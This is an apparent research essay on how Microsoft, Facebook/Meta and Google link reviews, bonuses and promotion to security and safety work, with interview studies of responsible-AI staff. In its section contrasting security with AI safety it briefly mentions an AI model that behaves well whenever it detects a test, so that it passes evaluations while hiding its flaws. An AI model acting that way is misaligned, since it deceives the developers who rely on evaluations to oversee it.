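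The incomplete fixes are more awkward for the company because its engineers wrote them in 2025, under the new policy. That policy should encourage careful, hard-to-see work such as checking whether a fix also blocks close variants of an attack. But these fixes are weak evidence about a company that repairs many flaws every month. Judging the trend would require knowing how often Microsoft's fixes are incomplete and whether that has changed since 2024.

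### Why nobody can isolate the effect of reviews

Microsoft used reward, social expectation and selection together. Smith's (2024) written testimony to Congress, *Microsoft’s work to strengthen cybersecurity protection*, described the equivalent of 34,000 full-time engineers working on the Secure Future Initiative. The company had hired 1,600 more security engineers that year and planned to add 800 posts the next. It had appointed deputy security chiefs to oversee its engineering teams, and top executives now spent part of their weekly meeting on security. Later it recruited volunteer "security ambassadors", aiming for 5% of employees.

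Many of the improvements also needed little from individual employees. If the company switches off an old way of logging in, everyone stops using it, whether or not they care about their next Connect. The error that led to the 2023 breach also had a technical remedy. The Board concluded that automatic key replacement, or even just an alert for ageing keys, would have made the stolen key useless by 2023. Reviews could still have mattered by giving a manager a reason to assign people to that work instead of a new feature.

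Microsoft also introduced the policy after an unusually bad year, so some improvement was likely anyway. Because the policy covered every employee, Microsoft has no similar group outside it to compare them with.

For a few months, Microsoft did have something like a control group. When Hogan announced the priority, it was available to most employees, and the company was still working with its human resources teams abroad to extend it to the rest. Microsoft could compare how quickly engineers in early and late countries fixed security flaws in the autumn of 2024. Offices differ in other ways and the gap was short, so the comparison would miss a small effect, but it would take almost no work. Staggering the start at random would have been much better.

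In the same account that reported every employee had a Core Priority, Microsoft wrote that linking executives' pay to security had brought "measurable improvements", especially in keeping passwords and keys out of its code. This is plausible, since automated tools can count exposed passwords and an executive can order teams to remove them. However, Microsoft did not publish the figures or a comparison with areas that did not affect executives' pay.

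### Is it a box-ticking exercise?

Hogan wrote that the priority was "not a check-the-box compliance exercise", but it could become one. Everyone has to enter something, including staff in sales or finance who may make few decisions about security. An engineer can write a fluent paragraph in half an hour, while replacing a risky old system may take half a year and leave the engineer with few new features to show. If managers cannot tell whether a well-written entry reflects good security work, they will reward the writing, as in Holmström's box-ticking example.

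The slogan "security above all else" is another weakness. Employees know that no company really follows it, because a company that did would never release anything. They will judge the policy by who gets promoted. If someone skips a security check to meet a deadline and is promoted anyway, the review form may even do harm, because colleagues will conclude that the company only wants them to say they prioritize security.

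The strongest argument for the policy is that it makes careful work easier to see. An engineer who spent March repairing an old login system can record that work in the compulsory security section, and the manager must read it. Smith told Congress that he liked the form because it gets every employee to think about what they have done and could do.

Smith's broader argument drew on total quality management, which Toyota and other Japanese carmakers used to build their reputation for reliability in the 1980s. Microsoft would treat security as the most important part of a product's quality and reward all employees for finding problems, reporting them, helping to fix them and sharing the lessons. This describes the desired conduct better than anything in Hogan's memo. It also covers employees outside the security team, who are often the first to notice something odd.

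The Core Priority seems a sensible, low-effort addition to the engineering work, but a poor substitute for it. Box-ticking in the sales department wastes some time but does little other harm. It matters more among engineers, whose managers could ask for specific examples, such as a flaw the engineer reported or a release they held back, and check a few. Microsoft has not said that it does this.

### Is the priority still in force, and does it cover AI?

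The policy, or something close to it, appears to have continued into 2026. Microsoft described the Core Priority by name in October 2025. In July 2026 it called security "a core responsibility for every employee" and listed stronger performance expectations among its work on culture. Its summaries that month did not use the name, so the company may have changed the policy's form or merged it with something else, but nothing in them suggests that reviews have stopped covering security.

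Microsoft has not announced an equivalent policy for AI safety. Its executive pay scheme for fiscal 2025 has a category for security but none for AI safety, so no set part of the bonus depends on AI safety. The measures behind the share awards include neither. Responsible AI comes up only in the directors' comments. They praised Nadella, under the heading of culture, for promoting "responsible AI innovation and diffusion", and Smith for sponsoring efforts to strengthen responsible AI practices. For ordinary staff, Microsoft's expectations about AI have been more about using it than about safety.

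### Where security and AI safety differ

A company could adapt the form for AI safety by changing one word, but the measurements behind it would be much harder to copy. Security specialists broadly agree on many precautions, so Microsoft can count how many accounts have a login method that resists phishing and be fairly sure that a higher number is better. The Review Board could likewise compare Microsoft's controls with those of other cloud providers. AI developers have fewer agreed precautions. They can count how many evaluations they ran on a model, but they often disagree about whether a good result means that the model is safe.

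Security also has attackers who keep testing the defences. Their attacks reveal weaknesses, because a weak system at a company like Microsoft will sooner or later be attacked. Some AI failures come to light in a similar way, for instance when users find out how to get dangerous instructions from a model. Others may stay hidden. A model that behaves well whenever it detects a test can pass every evaluation, and its developers may learn of the problem only after they have given it more power.

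The contrast is easy to exaggerate. Hackers who steal email try not to leave traces, and nine months after Microsoft discovered the 2023 breach, it still did not know how the hackers responsible had got the key. Security metrics can mislead too, since a company can protect 99.97% of its accounts and still lose its secrets through an unprotected one.

Some AI safety work is security work, especially preventing the theft of the files that make up a trained model. A frontier lab could adopt Microsoft's approach to this work almost unchanged. It could also check whether an engineer promptly reported a strange test result or reran a botched evaluation, just as Microsoft can check whether someone considered security at the start of a project. A lab has no counterpart to Microsoft's 99.97% figure for judgements such as whether a model is safe enough to release, and a review of those judgements would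 depend far more on whether the manager understands the work.

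## Facebook: bonuses for progress on social problems

Before Microsoft made security part of each employee's own review, Facebook (renamed Meta in 2021) had tried something broader, making progress on social problems part of a single figure that affects everybody's bonus. Facebook's ranking systems choose which posts billions of people see, so the harms differ somewhat from the ones that frontier labs fear most. But the clash between a company's safety goals and a product team's targets is similar, and it is easier to study at Facebook because a journalist and a whistleblower made so much of it public.

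### The 2019 change

According to Entrepreneur, Facebook calculated a bonus from the employee's eligible earnings, a personal bonus target, individual performance and company performance. Until 2019 it judged company performance on six factors. *Facebook’s Employee Bonuses Now Hinge on ‘Social’ Progress* (Lev-Ram, 2019) listed user growth, increased sharing and better products among them.

Chief executive Mark Zuckerberg announced new bonus criteria to staff on 5 February 2019. The company performance part of the bonus formula would now depend on four goals: progress on the major social issues facing the company, new products that improve people's lives, support for businesses that use Facebook, and better communication about what the company does. The social issues included misinformation, hate speech, privacy and security. The rest of the formula stayed the same.

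Facebook gave none of the goals a fixed weight and let a committee of directors decide the result. Mike Schroepfer, then chief technology officer, told Lev-Ram that there was no easy formula for measuring progress and that "this is going to be our first time figuring this out". He mentioned figures the company already tracked, such as how many fake accounts it took down each day. That number rises when Facebook tries harder or when more people create fake accounts.

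### What one engineer could gain

The figures in this example are illustrative. Suppose an engineer earns $160,000 and has a bonus target of 15%, and that Facebook multiplies the four parts together:

bonus = $160,000 × 15% × individual percentage × company percentage

With both percentages at 100%, the engineer's bonus is $24,000. If the directors raise the company percentage to 110% because Facebook has made excellent progress on social problems, the engineer gets another $2,400. But Facebook had nearly 36,000 employees, and if they all contributed equally to that progress, the engineer's own efforts account for only about seven cents of the increase.

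Even an exceptional engineer who alone produced 1% of the company's progress would gain only $24. Individual performance affects bonuses much more. Fortune (2023) reported that staff rated "meets most expectations" had an individual multiplier of 85% until Meta lowered it that year.

| What happens | Effect on the engineer's bonus |
|---|---|
| The engineer contributes an average share of a ten-point rise in the company percentage | +$0.07 |
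| The engineer contributes 1% of that rise | +$24 |
| The engineer's individual percentage falls from 100% to 85% | −$3,600 |

An engineer whose safety work led to a missed team target, and so to a lower rating, would therefore lose thousands of dollars and gain almost nothing. The average contribution adds seven cents to each of 36,000 bonuses, so the company pays about $2,400 for it. Nearly all of that goes to other people, which economists call the free-rider problem.

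A shared bonus can still work if staff take it as a sign of what Zuckerberg wants. Senior executives, whose decisions affect the whole company, could also respond by changing the goals they set for teams, which would make each employee's personal incentive matter less.

### What the teams were working towards

The bonuses do not seem to have changed pay incentives much. In *How Facebook got addicted to spreading misinformation*, an investigation for MIT Technology Review, Hao (2021) reported that pay incentives still depended on engagement and growth two years after Zuckerberg's announcement. "Engagement" covers anything people do on the site, such as posting, commenting, sharing or just looking.

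According to Hao, a Facebook team that trained a new AI model tried it on a small group of users and measured the effect on likes, comments and shares. If engagement fell too much, the team discarded the model. Otherwise it released the model and kept monitoring engagement. Models that ranked posts had to pass this test, and so did models built to catch harmful posts that broke Facebook's rules. Krishna Gade, who managed news feed engineers from 2016 to 2018, said the engineers got an alert every few days when a figure such as likes or comments was down.

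Employees' reviews and salaries also depended on completing projects, so they learned to drop the ones that met resistance from above. A former AI researcher told Hao about a proposal to show less gloomy material to users who seemed depressed, which would have meant no longer ranking posts for engagement alone. Leaders hesitated over any such change. A Facebook spokesperson could find no record of the proposal. In 2017 Chris Cox, the chief product officer, set up a task force on political polarisation. It found that reducing polarisation would reduce engagement, and it described some of its ideas as "antigrowth". Most of the ideas did not go ahead, and the group disbanded.

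The short bonus period may have made matters worse. The Irish Times reported that the new bonus criteria applied to the first half of 2019. Six months is long enough to see whether a change has produced more comments, but possibly too short to see whether it has made the site so unpleasant that people leave. Safety work that benefits the company over three years can still count against an employee in a six-month review.

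Hao's account also describes a political obstacle that paying engineers differently would not have removed. Staff working for Joel Kaplan, the head of global policy, blocked a medical misinformation detector because it affected conservative users more than liberal ones. A former researcher said that the change they demanded would have made the detector useless. Kaplan's spokesperson denied any pattern of such behaviour and said that the press had mischaracterised individual cases.

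Facebook's Responsible AI team also depended heavily on Zuckerberg. It started in April 2018 with five people and struggled to get resources. In September, after Republican politicians accused Facebook of bias, Zuckerberg met the team's leader, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, and made bias in AI models the priority. The team then received more money and staff. It built a tool for testing whether models treat groups of users fairly, but in 2021 product teams were still free to ignore it, while the engagement test was part of the normal process. Facebook denied that it had pursued this work to protect growth, and told Hao it had set up the team "because it was the right thing to do".

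Much of this comes from former employees, many of them anonymous and some presumably unhappy with the company. But Gade spoke under his own name, and the replies Hao printed mostly dispute motives and particular incidents, not how Facebook tested its models.

### How Facebook ranked "meaningful" interactions

Frances Haugen, a data scientist who had worked on political misinformation, left Facebook in May 2021 with copies of tens of thousands of internal documents. CBS News' *Whistleblower's SEC complaint* summarises the complaints her lawyers then made to the US securities regulator. One concerns a measure called "meaningful social interactions" (MSI).

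The meaningful social interactions (MSI) metric began as an attempt to improve the site. In 2018 Zuckerberg announced that Facebook would give priority to posts that led people to interact, especially with friends and family, rather than to the time they spent on the site. But angry comments also counted as interactions, and employees who studied the results found that a link was likely to get more traffic if it provoked more negative comments. Haugen later told British legislators that hate speech and bullying could count as meaningful interactions until November 2020.

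One possible remedy was to remove "downstream MSI", the part of the ranking that rewarded a post for the further interactions it was likely to get as people shared it. Haugen told the US Senate that Zuckerberg considered the options in April 2020 and chose to keep it, Good Morning America reported. CBS News described an internal memo in which a researcher wrote that Zuckerberg did not want to go ahead with parts of a plan to reduce bad content in the news feed "if there was material tradeoff" with engagement.

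That leaves room for fixes that barely reduce engagement, and Facebook did adopt some. In late 2018, Zuckerberg acknowledged that posts attract more engagement the closer they come to breaking the rules. The proposed solution was AI models that would detect such "borderline" posts and push them down the feed. Product teams could then keep ranking by engagement while models built by others dealt with the side effects. This works only as well as the detection does. One internal study in Haugen's documents estimated that Facebook acted against about 2% of hate speech, and another estimated that it deleted less than 5%.

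Facebook's public figures looked far better. The company reported that, of the hate speech it removed, its software had found about 97% before any user complained, but this figure excludes the hate speech it missed. Guy Rosen, the vice president in charge of this work, wrote that the prevalence of hate speech had roughly halved in nine months, to 0.05%. Prevalence is hate speech's share of the content users see, so it can be tiny even if the company deletes only a few percent of hateful posts. All these figures could be accurate, and directors deciding how much "progress" deserves a bonus could justify almost any answer by choosing among them.

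Haugen thought bonuses helped to explain why the downstream component survived. Nation Thailand's *Facebook whistleblower Frances Haugen tells lawmakers that meaningful reform is necessary* quotes her as saying, "If you hurt MSI, a bunch of people aren't going to get their bonuses." Zuckerberg disputed that Facebook rewarded people this way. Both may have been partly right, because managers could give better ratings to people whose teams raised MSI even if the bonus formula didn't mention it.

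### The company's replies

After Haugen's testimony, Monika Bickert, the head of global policy management, said, "We do not and we have not prioritized engagement over safety," according to Fortune (2021). A company spokesperson, Lena Pietsch, argued that polarisation in the United States had been growing for decades before Facebook existed, and that it was falling in some countries where people used Facebook more. This is a fair objection to blaming MSI for the state of American politics, but it has less force against the narrower finding that the ranking favoured posts that made people angry.

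Facebook also pointed to its spending and staffing. By February 2019 it had more than 30,000 people working on safety and security, including contractors, up from 10,000 a couple of years earlier. Most of that growth came before the bonus change, so it can't be a result of it. Haugen responded to Facebook's argument at a hearing in October 2021, saying that even $14 billion a year would prove little if the job needed $25 billion (UK Parliament, *Consideration of government’s draft Online Safety Bill*, 2021). Haugen had repeatedly warned that important teams were short of staff, and was told that Facebook does "unimaginable things" with few resources. Meanwhile, the company planned to hire 10,000 engineers in Europe to work on virtual worlds.

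In the same hearing, Haugen said that Facebook promoted people who were good at concentrating on the goals they were given, not necessarily those who asked about public safety. She said colleagues admired whoever could move a metric by cutting the most corners. If this is right, a shared bonus competed with promotion and team culture as well as individual ratings.

The company's other main objection was that the leaked documents were selective. Haugen chose what to copy, and outsiders cannot count the safety proposals that Facebook accepted readily. Research on Instagram, which Facebook owns, shows how much selection can matter. Haugen's complaint quoted the finding that the app made body image problems worse for one in three teenage girls. Instagram replied that on 11 of 12 problems, the girls who struggled were more likely to say that the app made them better than that it made them worse.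 Even so, the objection does little to weaken the evidence about a specific decision, such as the one in April 2020.

It is unclear whether the new bonus helped. Rosen reported a fall in hate speech, which is the best evidence of improvement, and credited most of it to Facebook's own efforts. But the company was also under pressure from Congress, regulators and advertisers, and its detection software was getting better. As at Microsoft, the change covered all staff at once, so there was no comparison group.

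### What Meta rewards in 2025 and 2026

Meta's reviews have changed since then, but the 2019 goal has survived, at least formally. Meta's *Proxy Statement* (2026), its annual report to shareholders on pay and governance, lists "Make progress on societal issues related to our business" as one of four company priorities for 2025. The goal still has no fixed weight.

The directors set the company percentage for executives' 2025 bonuses at 115%. They cited a 22% rise in revenue, 3.58 billion daily users, new wearable devices, and the hiring of AI researchers for a new laboratory. They wrote that they had considered all four priorities, but mentioned no progress on societal issues.

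An executive has more reason than an engineer to care about the company percentage. Ten points were worth about $200,000 to Andrew Bosworth, the chief technology officer, but he also received shares worth $22 million that year. *Meta's New Executive Pay Plan Ties Nearly $1 Billion to Stock Performance* (Chen and Yu, 2026) describes further awards that pay out if Meta's share price and market value rise far enough. Zuckerberg takes a salary of $1 and no bonus, so the societal priority doesn't directly affect the pay of the person who makes the biggest decisions. Proxy Impact's *Report on the Feasibility of Linking Child Safety Improvements to Executive Compensation* (May 2026) argued for a shareholder proposal asking the directors to study whether executive pay could depend on child safety. Zuckerberg controls the company's voting shares, so such a proposal has little chance without his support.

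For ordinary staff, the rating has become more important. Angelo (2026), in *Meta is changing its performance review to reward output over effort*, gave the scale for Checkpoint, the review system that Meta planned for 2026:

| Rating | Expected share of staff | Individual multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Outstanding | about 20% | 200% |
| Excellent | about 70% | 115% |
| Needs Improvement | about 7% | up to 50% |
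| Not Meeting Expectations | about 3% | 0 |

Mediaweek made clear that the percentages apply to an employee's base bonus, not salary. For the engineer in the example, moving from "Excellent" to "Outstanding" for a whole year would add $20,400. People with low ratings also risk losing their jobs, since Meta cut about 5% of its workforce in 2025, targeting low performers.

Meta reserves the top grade for "outsized impact". Preventing a disaster ought to qualify, but an engineer would have to persuade a manager that the disaster would otherwise have happened. Meta also judged staff by how much they used AI until September 2026, when it dropped this measure in favour of the quality and impact of their work, according to Sina's *Meta宣布调整AI绩效考核标准，“刷Token”行为被明确否定* (2026).

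### From human reviewers to questionnaires

Meta used to have a partial safeguard against these incentives. Before a new feature could reach billions of users, reviewers outside the product team had to approve it. They asked, for example, whether it would invade privacy, harm children or spread misleading content. Their approval mattered because their job was to find problems, not to launch the feature.

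In spring 2025 Meta began to automate this work. In *Meta plans to replace humans with AI*, Allyn and Bond (2025) reported for the US broadcaster NPR, based on internal documents, that software would soon handle up to 90% of risk assessments. A product team fills in a questionnaire about its project and usually gets an instant decision, which lists the risks and what the team must do about them. The team then confirms that it has met these requirements. People no longer review projects by default. They still review some, including those with new kinds of risk, but the product team decides whether to ask for a review.

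Zvika Krieger, Meta's director of responsible innovation until 2022, pointed out that most engineers and product managers are not privacy experts and that the company does not mainly assess them on privacy. It assesses product teams partly on how fast they launch products. In terms of the multitask model, Meta had assigned a hard-to-measure task to separate staff, then gave much of it back to people with strong rewards for shipping. Krieger added that some earlier self-assessments had become box-ticking exercises that missed serious risks.

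Meta replied that it was automating only low-risk decisions, that people would still handle "novel and complex issues" and that it audits the automated decisions. However, the documents showed that it was also considering automation for sensitive areas, including AI safety and risks to young people. Meta's Irish headquarters was to keep making decisions about products in the European Union, where the law is stricter. TechRepublic's *Meta’s Automating 90% of Risk Assessments, ‘Creating Higher Risks’ Says Former Exec* quoted the company as saying it had invested more than $8 billion in its privacy programme.

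Katie Harbath, who spent a decade working on public policy at Facebook, thought automation could cut duplicated effort, as long as people kept a check on it. Software also applies the same questions to everyone and can't be intimidated by a senior manager. But it relies on answers from a team that wants to launch, and an engineer can describe a risky feature in reassuring terms without quite lying. Audits would discourage this if a misleading answer lowered someone's performance rating, but Meta has not said whether it does.

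### When a shared bonus meets a team target

Facebook's bonus rewarded "progress", which depends on thousands of people, and never specified what a ranking engineer should do differently. Microsoft's review form has its faults, but it includes a question for each employee to answer. A larger company-wide bonus would not have solved the problem, because the shared reward would need to be more than 50,000 times as large to offset an average engineer's $3,600 loss in the example.

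Shared bonuses suit people who can change the shared result, and at Facebook only a handful of executives could. Their bonuses have to give social progress enough weight to compete with the share price, and the directors should have to explain what they awarded the bonuses for. Meta's directors did not explain the 115% they gave for 2025, and the weight on social progress was probably too small.

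For everyone else, the company has to change the team's target. Facebook already tested each model's effect on engagement with a small group of users. It could have measured the effect on harmful content in the same experiment and refused to launch any model that made the problem noticeably worse. It could also have lowered targets to account for engagement lost to safety work. Suppose a ranking team must raise interactions by 1% in six months, and a fix that reduces misinformation lowers them by 0.4%. If the company wants the fix, it can reduce the target to 0.6% so that nobody on the team gets a worse rating for making it.

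Teams might exaggerate how much a fix sets them back in order to get an easier target, so somebody outside the team should measure it. At a frontier lab, the adjustment could be as simple as moving a deadline. If evaluators need three more weeks to test a model, managers can give the product team three more weeks to launch it.

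## Promotion for shipping: Google and interview studies of AI staff

Team targets like Facebook's affect what engineers do over the next few months, but the hope of promotion can shape their choice of projects for years, because a higher level brings more pay for as long as they stay. Two former Google employees said that people there who wanted to be promoted had good reason to launch something new.

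### How launches helped people get promoted

Henderson, who had worked at Google for more than ten years, described its older promotion system in *Software Engineering at Google* (2017). Engineers could nominate themselves, or their managers could nominate them. The candidate, colleagues and the manager each wrote an assessment, and a committee decided. This limits favouritism by a single manager, but committee members may know the work only from documents, and launches are easy to document.

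In Warp's *The Google Incentive Mismatch*, a former head of Google Sheets recalled that users wanted modest repairs, such as better charts. The engineers wanted to make them but also wanted promotion, so the team put the repairs off in favour of projects that would look better to a promotion committee. A faulty chart tool is hardly dangerous, but repairing one has the same drawback as careful testing, because the product looks much the same afterwards.

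Engineers also wrote design documents after building a feature, only to explain it to the committee. A document written beforehand lets colleagues point out risks while the plan can still change. A lab that asked for proof of safety work in promotion cases might likewise receive risk assessments written months after the launch.

In Fox Business' *Former Google employee*, an anonymous former employee said more bluntly that to get promoted, "you have to launch and you have to land". Landing meant that the public release went smoothly and the company had a plan for problems. This requirement partly protects against faults that appear within weeks, but not against those that appear after the promotion. Google replied that these were one person's old claims and misrepresented how it launches AI products.

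Promoting people for launches does less harm if nobody can launch without meeting safety requirements. Henderson reported that any change users would notice needed approval from people outside the team, who checked areas including privacy, security and reliability. This gives an ambitious engineer a reason to get the security work done, at least well enough to pass. AI ethics reviews rarely gave engineers the same reason. Two employees told Bloomberg that these reviews were almost entirely voluntary in 2023 (*Google’s Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say*, reprinted in Insurance Journal, 2023). Exceptions included research papers, some cloud products and sensitive areas such as biometrics.

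Google's teams set quarterly goals, but Henderson wrote that their scores on these goals did not feed directly into anyone's review. Teams scored their progress from 0 to 1 and normally showed the scores to the whole company. They aimed for an average of only 0.65, which encouraged them to set ambitious goals. Engineers still tried to score well because their colleagues would see the result. A lab could do the same with safety goals, such as the share of odd test results that a team has explained. Staff would have less reason to cheat than if their pay depended on the score.

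### From committees to managers

The system Google introduced in 2022 gave managers most of the say over promotions, according to Ryan in *Google rethinks employee reviews and promotions process*. A manager can notice careful work that would never reach a committee's file, but may also have promised someone a launch date and so have a reason to favour speed.

The new system also made low ratings more common. Victor's *10,000 Google Employees Could Be Rated as Low Performers* reported that Google asked managers to put 6% of staff, roughly 10,000 people, in the lowest group for their impact on the business, up from 2%. Managers could use the ratings to deny people bonuses and share grants. An engineer who spent half a year on testing therefore had more to fear if their manager saw little business impact in it. These reports describe the start of the system, and Google may have changed the percentages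 since.

### What the job ladder credits

*Knowledge Sharing*, a chapter of a book by Google engineers, quotes the leadership section of the company's job ladder for software engineers. Google expects leaders to improve their team's psychological safety, defuse tensions and set an example of the company's values. The section includes the line "Jerks are not good leaders." At the highest levels, examples of leadership include mentoring junior staff and reviewing other people's code and designs.

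None of this is easy to count, so Google evidently thinks promotion criteria can cover more than launches. The chapter also acknowledges that written criteria are not enough, and warns against praising some values while rewarding others. But the published passages give credit for creating conditions that help people speak up about risk, and do not mention work on AI safety or responsibility. They also apply to software engineers in general. None of these accounts covers promotion at Google DeepMind, the company's frontier lab, so it is unclear whether safety work counts towards promotion there.

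A former Google employee said that when they asked to work on fairness in machine learning, which means reducing bias in models, managers discouraged it so persistently that it hurt their performance review. The managers complained that it got in the way of the employee's "real work", Insurance Journal reported. This is a single anonymous account, and other managers may have been more welcoming.

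Google's launch of its chatbot Bard in March 2023 shows how little influence product reviewers could have. A month earlier, an employee had posted a plea not to launch it, which nearly 7,000 colleagues viewed. Members of the responsible innovation team then concluded in a risk evaluation that Bard was not ready. Their leader, Jen Gennai, overruled them, according to people familiar with the matter. Gennai said that she had added to the list of risks and passed it to senior leaders, who approved a limited experimental launch. Some employees thought that the checks were sufficient and that Bard was safer than its rivals. They may have been right about the product, but a reviewer who watched this happen would have learned that a launch could go ahead despite a negative finding.

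### Volunteers whose work did not count

Interviews at other companies suggest that Google was not unusual. Rakova, Yang and colleagues interviewed 26 people at 19 organisations in late 2019 for *Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (2021). All of them worked on "responsible AI", a broad term for efforts to make AI systems fair and accountable. Eleven volunteered for this work on top of their official jobs, and 14 did it alone.

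The volunteers had trouble fitting this work into their performance evaluations. Some investigated possible bias in models about to go into use, at some risk to their careers. In several cases, the company created a full-time team only after volunteers had found problems through unpaid work.

Interviewees said most often that their employers judged them on work that brought in revenue. People in product teams had to express their results as clicks or new users, even when these had little to do with the harm they were trying to prevent. Some companies also rewarded complicated technical solutions whether or not anyone needed them. This is bad for safety when the best solution is simple, such as leaving AI out of a feature.

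A few organisations did better by making responsible AI part of people's paid jobs. Some also rewarded staff for educating colleagues or taking risks for the public good.

### Agreeable colleagues with a launch date

People who promote ethics inside technology companies mostly described their colleagues as friendly in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023). The researchers conducted 25 interviews, mainly with current or former ethics staff, but including four with people who worked on machine learning without an ethics role. They also spent about 40 hours at talks, conferences and webinars.

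Product teams tended to welcome ethics staff until their advice threatened a deadline. One interviewee, whom the researchers call Sam, faced pressure to get the product out but no hostility. Companies judged employees by their contributions to a few main metrics, such as revenue or monthly users, so somebody who delayed a launch to look into an ethical problem could risk a promotion.

"James", a doctoral student who had interned at a company that depended on engagement, said his job was to justify restricting harmful features by finding evidence that leaving them alone would lose the company more money. He never saw evidence that strong. Since the company's default was to leave such features alone, any uncertainty about the harm counted in favour of the product.

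James also had three bosses in three months because the company kept reorganising. Ethics staff relied on personal relationships, and each reorganisation could break them. A reorganisation could also hurt their reviews, since a new manager would not have seen their earlier work to prevent problems.

The conflict between ethics and performance may be smaller than product teams think. "Dave", who worked in trust and safety, often encountered the fear that fairness fixes would make a model less accurate, but did not find this in practice. He had an interest in saying so, but a company could easily test the claim by measuring accuracy before and after each fix. If he is right, showing engineers the results might achieve more than a new bonus.

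Many product managers may never have had to weigh shipping against safety. Ali and colleagues asked ten product managers they knew at large technology firms about responsible AI. Six replied, and only one of them had heard of a responsible AI team at their company.

### Unclear duties and clear deadlines

Product managers decide much of what a software team works on and when, and ethics staff often see them as the people to persuade. For *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers*, Smith, Luka and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 product managers in the United States and surveyed 303 people in product-related jobs, mostly in the United States, Britain and Canada. All of them used generative AI in their everyday work or were building it into products.

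Many interviewees did not know what using AI responsibly required of them. One, "Jae", said that people don't know what to test, or why. Another assumed that colleagues in other departments had already approved whatever reached him. Their other duties were much clearer. Jae said that "promotions and rewards are very tied to shipping stuff", and warned that stopping people from shipping without telling them how to proceed would be a disaster for the company. This is one person's account, but interviewees frequently described a conflict between responsible use and short-term, measurable results.

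The survey asked which challenges respondents or their teams had faced in using generative AI responsibly:

| Challenge | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Unclear what "responsibility" looks like | 76.6% |
| Lack of resources or tools | 46.2% |
| Lack of training | 39.3% |
| Lack of incentives | 37.0% |
| Unclear expectations or relevance to own role | 17.2% |
| None | 27.4% |

The top figure and the 27.4% who ticked "None" add up to 104%, so either some people ticked both or one of the numbers is wrong. Far fewer people said they were unsure what was expected of them or how responsibility was relevant to their role. Perhaps most knew that it was part of their job but could not have said what it involved. An instruction such as "rerun the test if the settings were wrong" would help them more than another statement of principles.

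About 80% of respondents had taken at least one step towards responsible use. The most common was protecting private data, at 46.9%. Only 25.4% had audited an AI tool, and 14.2% had done adversarial testing, in which people deliberately try to make a system misbehave. Clear incentives were associated with most of these practices, but the link was not statistically significant for privacy or for documenting data and models. Smith and colleagues concluded that individuals can take steps that require few resources without explicit incentives, but need the company's backing for more demanding ones. Even the less demanding steps were more common where employers had policies, principles or committed leaders.

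People whose employer had a policy on generative AI were much more likely to report adversarial testing. The researchers put the difference at about fourteen times, but this is an odds ratio, which exaggerates the difference in likelihood. If 5% of people without a policy reported such testing, an odds ratio of 14.44 would imply that 43% of those with one did, which is between eight and nine times the share. The policy didn't necessarily cause the testing, because a company that takes the risks seriously will probably both write a policy and hire testers.

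The product managers saw themselves as "guardrails" who uphold standards set by others, rather than gatekeepers who decide what is acceptable. If ethics staff look to product managers for a decision, and product managers look to executives who are thinking about growth, a doubtful product can reach the public without anyone deciding it was safe enough.

### What it costs to raise a problem

Without formal authority, ethics staff have to rely on persuasion. "Ayesha", who had worked at several technology companies, described having to message engineers often enough to get things done but not so often as to annoy them. "Kate" rarely used the words "fairness" or "ethics" and instead offered to help teams build a better product. This approach probably works for a flaw that customers would notice, but it is less useful when the safest choice is not to launch.

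Dave left a company where he had started the AI ethics work. He expected to end up either telling a team to cancel its launch or becoming a whistleblower afterwards, and saw no protection for himself in either case. He added that people in this position are often too junior to make such decisions. Sam said it was risky to be loud about slowing things down. In terms of the multitask model, these companies had put a negative incentive weight on safety work, though nobody had written it into a review form.

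Interviewees thought speaking up was harder on people from marginalised groups, who may feel more obliged to do it and meet more hostility when they do. Several mentioned Timnit Gebru, a Black computer scientist who co-led Google's ethical AI team until the company pushed her out in December 2020, in a dispute about fairness in its AI research. Staff at other companies took the dispute as a warning.

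A few of the people Rakova and colleagues interviewed described stress from the work, and some had left their organisations by October 2020. Technology workers change jobs often, so these departures may have had other causes.

### How far to trust the interviews

Interviews are useful for learning how people experience their incentives, which matters because employees act on what they think will get them promoted, even if the official criteria differ. But they are a poor way to measure how common a problem is. Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people to get 25 interviews. Many declined because of confidentiality agreements or legal advice, which may have excluded some of the worst stories. On the other hand, people with a grievance may have been keener to talk, and ethics staff have an interest in arguing that they need more power.

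The agreement between different groups is more persuasive. Product managers, supposedly the obstacle, gave much the same account of shipping and promotion as the people trying to slow them down. Google funded the study of product managers, and a large technology company helped recruit the interviewees.

It is less certain that the findings apply to frontier labs. Few of the participants seem to have trained frontier models. Most of the ethics staff worked on fairness and similar problems in ordinary products, and many of the survey's respondents worked in fields such as manufacturing and retail. A researcher who tests models for dangerous abilities may have more status at a frontier lab than a volunteer checking for bias had at a software company in 2019. The lab may also be under more pressure to release its next model quickly. None of the studies measured whether companies with better incentives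 made safer products.

### What the interviewees proposed

Many of the proposals would make safety work part of the normal process, so that nobody has to ask for it as a favour. Several of Ali and colleagues' interviewees wanted reviews to start while a product was still an idea, because advice that arrives just before a launch is hard to act on. A few already worked at companies that required an impact assessment at the start and sent sensitive cases to a committee, and most of these interviewees liked the arrangement. Required reviews would also mean that individuals didn't have to decide whether to intervene, which would spare them some of the personal toll.

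Others wanted companies to change what they measure. Rakova and colleagues' interviewees hoped that product teams' targets would include responsible AI and that performance evaluations would recognise work not measured in numbers. Someone had once advised Dave that getting a chief executive to adopt ethics as a main company metric would change everything.

It might change less than he hoped. When ethics staff showed engineers tools for measuring fairness, the engineers asked what score they had to reach, 80% or 85%, and often there was no good answer. A company can also lower its thresholds when a competitor gets ahead. Google scored its products for launch readiness, and in December 2022, as the company raced to catch up with ChatGPT, Gennai told her team that fairness might need only "80, 85 percent", though engineers still had to reach 100% on child safety.

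The most drastic proposal, a veto, came from a workshop that Rakova and colleagues held at a machine learning conference rather than from the interviews. Thirteen small groups discussed an imaginary AI company, and several wanted people at many levels to be able to stop an AI system without anyone being able to overrule them. Such a veto would have settled the argument over Bard at once, but it would also let one mistaken person block a useful product. A lab might therefore prefer to give the veto to a small committee whose members' pay and promotion do not depend on the product team.

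### A bonus for describing hazards

For *Exploring Opportunities in Usable Hazard Analysis Processes for AI Engineering*, Martelaro, Smith and Zilovic (2022) interviewed eight people who dealt with the risks of complex systems, out of 37 they had approached. One interviewee said a former employer let staff submit papers about possible failures and paid them a bonus if a failure they had described later occurred. The researchers did not name the company or report the size of the bonus, and there is no evidence of whether the scheme improved safety.

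The bonus rewards foresight, which an ordinary review tends to miss, and gives junior staff a reason to write down worries their manager would rather not hear. Because it depends on what happens later, an engineer cannot earn it just by writing a long document.

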